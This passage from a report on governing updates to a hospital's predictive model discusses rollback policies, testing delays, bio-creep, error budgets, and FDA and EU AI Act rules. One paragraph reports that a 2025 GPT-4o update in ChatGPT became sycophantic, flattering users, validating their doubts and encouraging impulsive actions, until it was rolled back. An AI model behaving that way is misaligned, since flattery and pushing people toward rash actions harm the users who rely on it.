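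The old model may also be out of date, since patients and practice keep changing while it is in storage. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, warn that an automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults were the reason for retraining. The hospital therefore needs a third option for when neither version is good enough, such as a published severity score or closer observation by nurses. It also needs an absolute minimum standard, because otherwise a poor model could pass by beating an even poorer one. Sadeghian and colleagues' system compares a new model with the old one and also rejects any model that does worse than always predicting the most common outcome.

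A fixed waiting period after a rollback is simple, but it can block updates when a real change calls for a new model. Sadeghian and colleagues built a data stream in which corrupted data triggered a rollback and a genuine change followed soon after. In all 30 runs, the change arrived while a system with a fixed wait of 5,000 cases was still barred from updating. That system's accuracy was 62%, compared with 67% for a system that resumed updating once the data looked clean. They designed this stream after an earlier one had shown no benefit, so the result shows only that the problem can occur. A hospital could likewise wait until the fault is repaired, rather than until a set date, before trying another update.

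According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back on 28 April. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Free users had the previous version again by 29 April, and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

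Three days is quick, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so a limit measured in days would have protected few of them. A limit on the number of people exposed would have been safer. Restoring the old model also could not reverse anything users had done on the new one's advice. The choice of outcome mattered too. OpenAI's first statement, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A hospital could make the same mistake if it judged its alerts by how nurses rated them in the first week.

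### Weighing a bad update against a late one

A long test protects people from a harmful update but delays a useful one. Two studies from 2026 suggest that people can lose a lot from that delay.

Sadeghian and colleagues replayed 13 data streams to compare seven policies for maintaining a model whose data change over time. Eight streams were real, including records of electricity prices, weather and flight delays, and the other five were real streams with added changes or faults. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks, each expressed as an equivalent number of wrong predictions.

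Their own policy was the most cautious of those that retrained. It retrained only after detecting a change, collecting enough labels and measuring a loss of accuracy. The new model then handled a fifth of the cases, then all of them while the old model ran silently. The policy restored the old model unless the new one was clearly ahead at the end of this trial.

The researchers expected this policy to do at least as well as the simpler ones everywhere, but it did not. When the penalty for one retraining equaled that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on one. (The study also considered retraining penalties of one-tenth and one-half of that for a wrong prediction.) Rollbacks could happen only during a trial, so removing the trial also removed every rollback. On a stream of forest records, the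 system without trials retrained about 99 times instead of 61 and made about 14,000 more correct predictions out of 581,000.

The trials had rejected many models that would have helped, and with the study's settings, a full cycle from the start of a change to the adoption of a new model took about 6,400 cases, or more than six weeks of admissions in the invented hospital. Sadeghian and colleagues also chose a stream of subtly corrupted data to test rollback. The policy rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, but it still performed much worse than the policies that kept retraining.

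The cautious policy did better when each retraining carried a high penalty, measured in wrong predictions. On four streams, it simultaneously beat never retraining, retraining on a schedule and retraining after every detected change. Each win held only within a range of penalties, which on one stream ran from 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining. At such penalties, removing the trial stage could also become harmful, because the system would then retrain many more times.

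Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied the same question for models that detect network attacks. When they replayed 13 sequences of real traffic in time order, a system that adopted every retrained model never did worse than one that kept its original model. They caution that this result does not show how often updates do harm or that harm cannot occur. In their controlled tests where the traffic did not change, adopting models trained on few examples lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

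The replay results depended heavily on the condition of the old model. Accuracy here is the average of the share of attacks the model caught and the share of normal traffic it let through. The "strict check" adopted a new model only if it beat the old one on 32 labeled cases.

| Replay | Original model's accuracy | Gain from adopting every update | Gain with the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wednesday, used on Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 points | +28.8 points |
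| A dataset on which the original model still worked fairly well | 82.9% | +8.4 points | +11.1 points |

When the original model had nearly stopped working, almost any replacement was an improvement and checking mostly caused delay. When the original was still fairly good, checking seemed to help. These comparisons are descriptive and the pattern had exceptions, but controlled tests of 250 proposed updates point the same way. The worse the incumbent had done in the preceding period, the more the update tended to help in the next one. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.57 across all updates and about 0.7 within each of the three test settings. Part of it is automatic, because a model doing badly has more room to improve. The size of the detected change in the data predicted almost nothing.

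Neither study shows that a hospital should adopt every update. Both weighted all errors of the same kind equally, and neither involved treatments that alter the outcome or nurses who lose trust in alerts. Their lesson that the default should depend on the incumbent still applies, so the hypothetical plan keeps the incumbent after an unclear result only if the incumbent still meets a minimum standard.

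A rough calculation can show how much delay is worth accepting. Suppose the hospital's past updates suggest that 80% of candidates prevent 2 serious events a week and 20% cause 5 extra ones, and that it will retrain again in a year:

| Policy | Expected events prevented in 52 weeks |
|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | 0 |
| Adopt the candidate and never check | 31 |
| Keep the incumbent during a 12-week test, then adopt only good candidates | 64 |
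| Adopt at once, and revert harmful candidates after six weeks | 77 |

Even though the third row assumes a perfect test, adopting the update at once with a working rollback still gives a better result. Six weeks is about how long a chart designed to detect this rise would take if the old rate were known and nothing else changed. The 12-week test would be better if the hospital needed more than 19 weeks to notice and reverse the harm, or if no benefit could justify the harm. The calculation leaves out false alarms, and its result depends on the guess that four candidates in five are good. A hospital with only three or four past updates has little evidence for that guess.

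### When small losses add up

The tolerance applies to one update, but organizations make many. GPT-4o in ChatGPT had five major updates in about its first year (Willison, 2025). If the invented hospital updates its model four times a year and each update raises the event rate by 0.2 percentage points, every update stays within a tolerance of 0.3 points. After two years, though, the rate has risen from 3% to 4.6%, which is 16 extra events a week.

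Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug has to be only "not much worse" than the one before. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. Poorly run trials make bio-creep more likely, because patients who receive the other group's treatment make the two groups look more alike. If 10% of patients do, the chance of clearing a treatment that should fail can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. A hospital has the same problem when engineers postpone a planned switch and the analyst still counts those hours by the schedule. That makes a test for any difference more cautious but a test against a tolerance easier to pass. The plan should therefore limit how many hours can run under the wrong version.

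*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies two simple policies for approving updates. One compares every candidate with the version now in use, which allows the rise from 3% to 4.6%. The other compares every candidate with the original version. It would block the second update in the example, because the total rise would then be 0.4 points. But the hospital could still lose its improvements under this policy. If several good updates had lowered the rate to 2.4%, the next could raise it to 3.2% and still pass.

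Instead, a candidate could be required to pass both comparisons and a third against the best version so far. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, similarly advises researchers to base the margin partly on the original trials against placebo. This is difficult for a hospital because the original version is no longer running. Its old results come from different patients and seasons, and bringing it back for every comparison would expose people to an outdated model.

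Dividing the tolerance among the updates doesn't work either. If ten updates share the 0.3 points equally, each gets 0.03 points. The required sample grows with the square of the reduction, so this tenfold cut raises it from 51,000 patients per version to 5.1 million. At 1,000 admissions a week, each version would have to run for 98 years.

*Error budgets* deal with a different part of the problem, which is that repeated testing gives bad updates repeated chances to get through by luck. If the hospital tests 20 candidates that are each just bad enough to fail, with a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. An error budget limits the chance of a mistake over the whole series. Balachandran suggests giving the k-th update a share proportional to 1/k², so that the shares never add up to more than the total, however many updates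 there are. With a total of 5%, they are:

| Update | Permitted chance of a false verdict |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% |
| 2nd | 0.76% |
| 3rd | 0.34% |
| 10th | 0.03% |

The number of patients needed increases moderately with later updates. In an ordinary test with 80% power, the tenth update would need about two and a half times as many patients as the first. A hospital that knew it would make exactly ten updates could instead test each at the 0.5% significance level. Each would then need about 1.6 times as many patients as the first update in the original plan.

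Balachandran writes that this schedule rules out bio-creep, but the schedule only makes it unlikely that an update worse than its tolerance will ever pass. It does not limit the sum of the losses the hospital has agreed to tolerate. In the example, the rate reached 4.6% even though all eight verdicts were correct.

Feng, Emerson and Simon use a more flexible budget based on *alpha-investing*. Each test uses up some of the permitted error, and each successful test restores some. They designed one policy to limit the expected number of bad approvals and another to limit the proportion of approvals that are bad. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without such limits. The two budgeted policies controlled it without greatly reducing how often good updates were approved.

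These simulations assumed that the patients and the data source stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees of such methods hold only under that condition. A hospital that retrains because its patients have changed therefore cannot fully rely on those guarantees. Strict guarantees can also block useful updates. In five of Fernández-Barrios and colleagues' replays, a rule with a guarantee for the system's whole lifetime adopted at most one new model and kept no more than 9% of the benefit of adopting them all.

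A workable compromise is to keep an error budget and also track the total loss across updates. The hospital could allow the event rate to rise by a total of 0.3 percentage points over the original 3%, measured on the chart with the fixed baseline. Once the estimated rise reached that limit, the next candidate would have to show an improvement. The estimate would be rough because other causes also affect the event rate, but the hospital would have to consider the total before approving another small loss.

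### What regulators require

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask for approval of future changes in advance by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device (US Food and Drug Administration [FDA], 2024). The FDA reviews the plan and the application together. If the FDA approves them, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans is not legally binding, except where it cites a law or regulation.

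The idea goes back to the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper. It proposed one document to list the planned changes and another to explain how the manufacturer would keep the device safe and effective. Feng, Emerson and Simon noted that the proposal did not specify how to decide whether an update was good enough. In December 2020, the FDA began a research project on safe change protocols with Feng and a colleague. A manufacturer could put much of the invented hospital's plan into such a document, including the tolerance, the tests and the conditions for reverting the update.

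The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line for *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and they need a new one after a *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system still meets the requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial, so providers have a reason to describe future retraining early. A hospital that substantially modifies a purchased system can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

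Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, in proportion to the risk, and Article 12 requires the systems to keep logs. Balachandran proposes using the record of each update test, including its tolerance, confidence level, verdict and stopping time, as evidence of compliance with both articles. The Act does not prescribe this or any other statistical test.

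Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Before planning an update, a provider should confirm which date now applies to its system and whether the FDA has revised its guidance since 2024.
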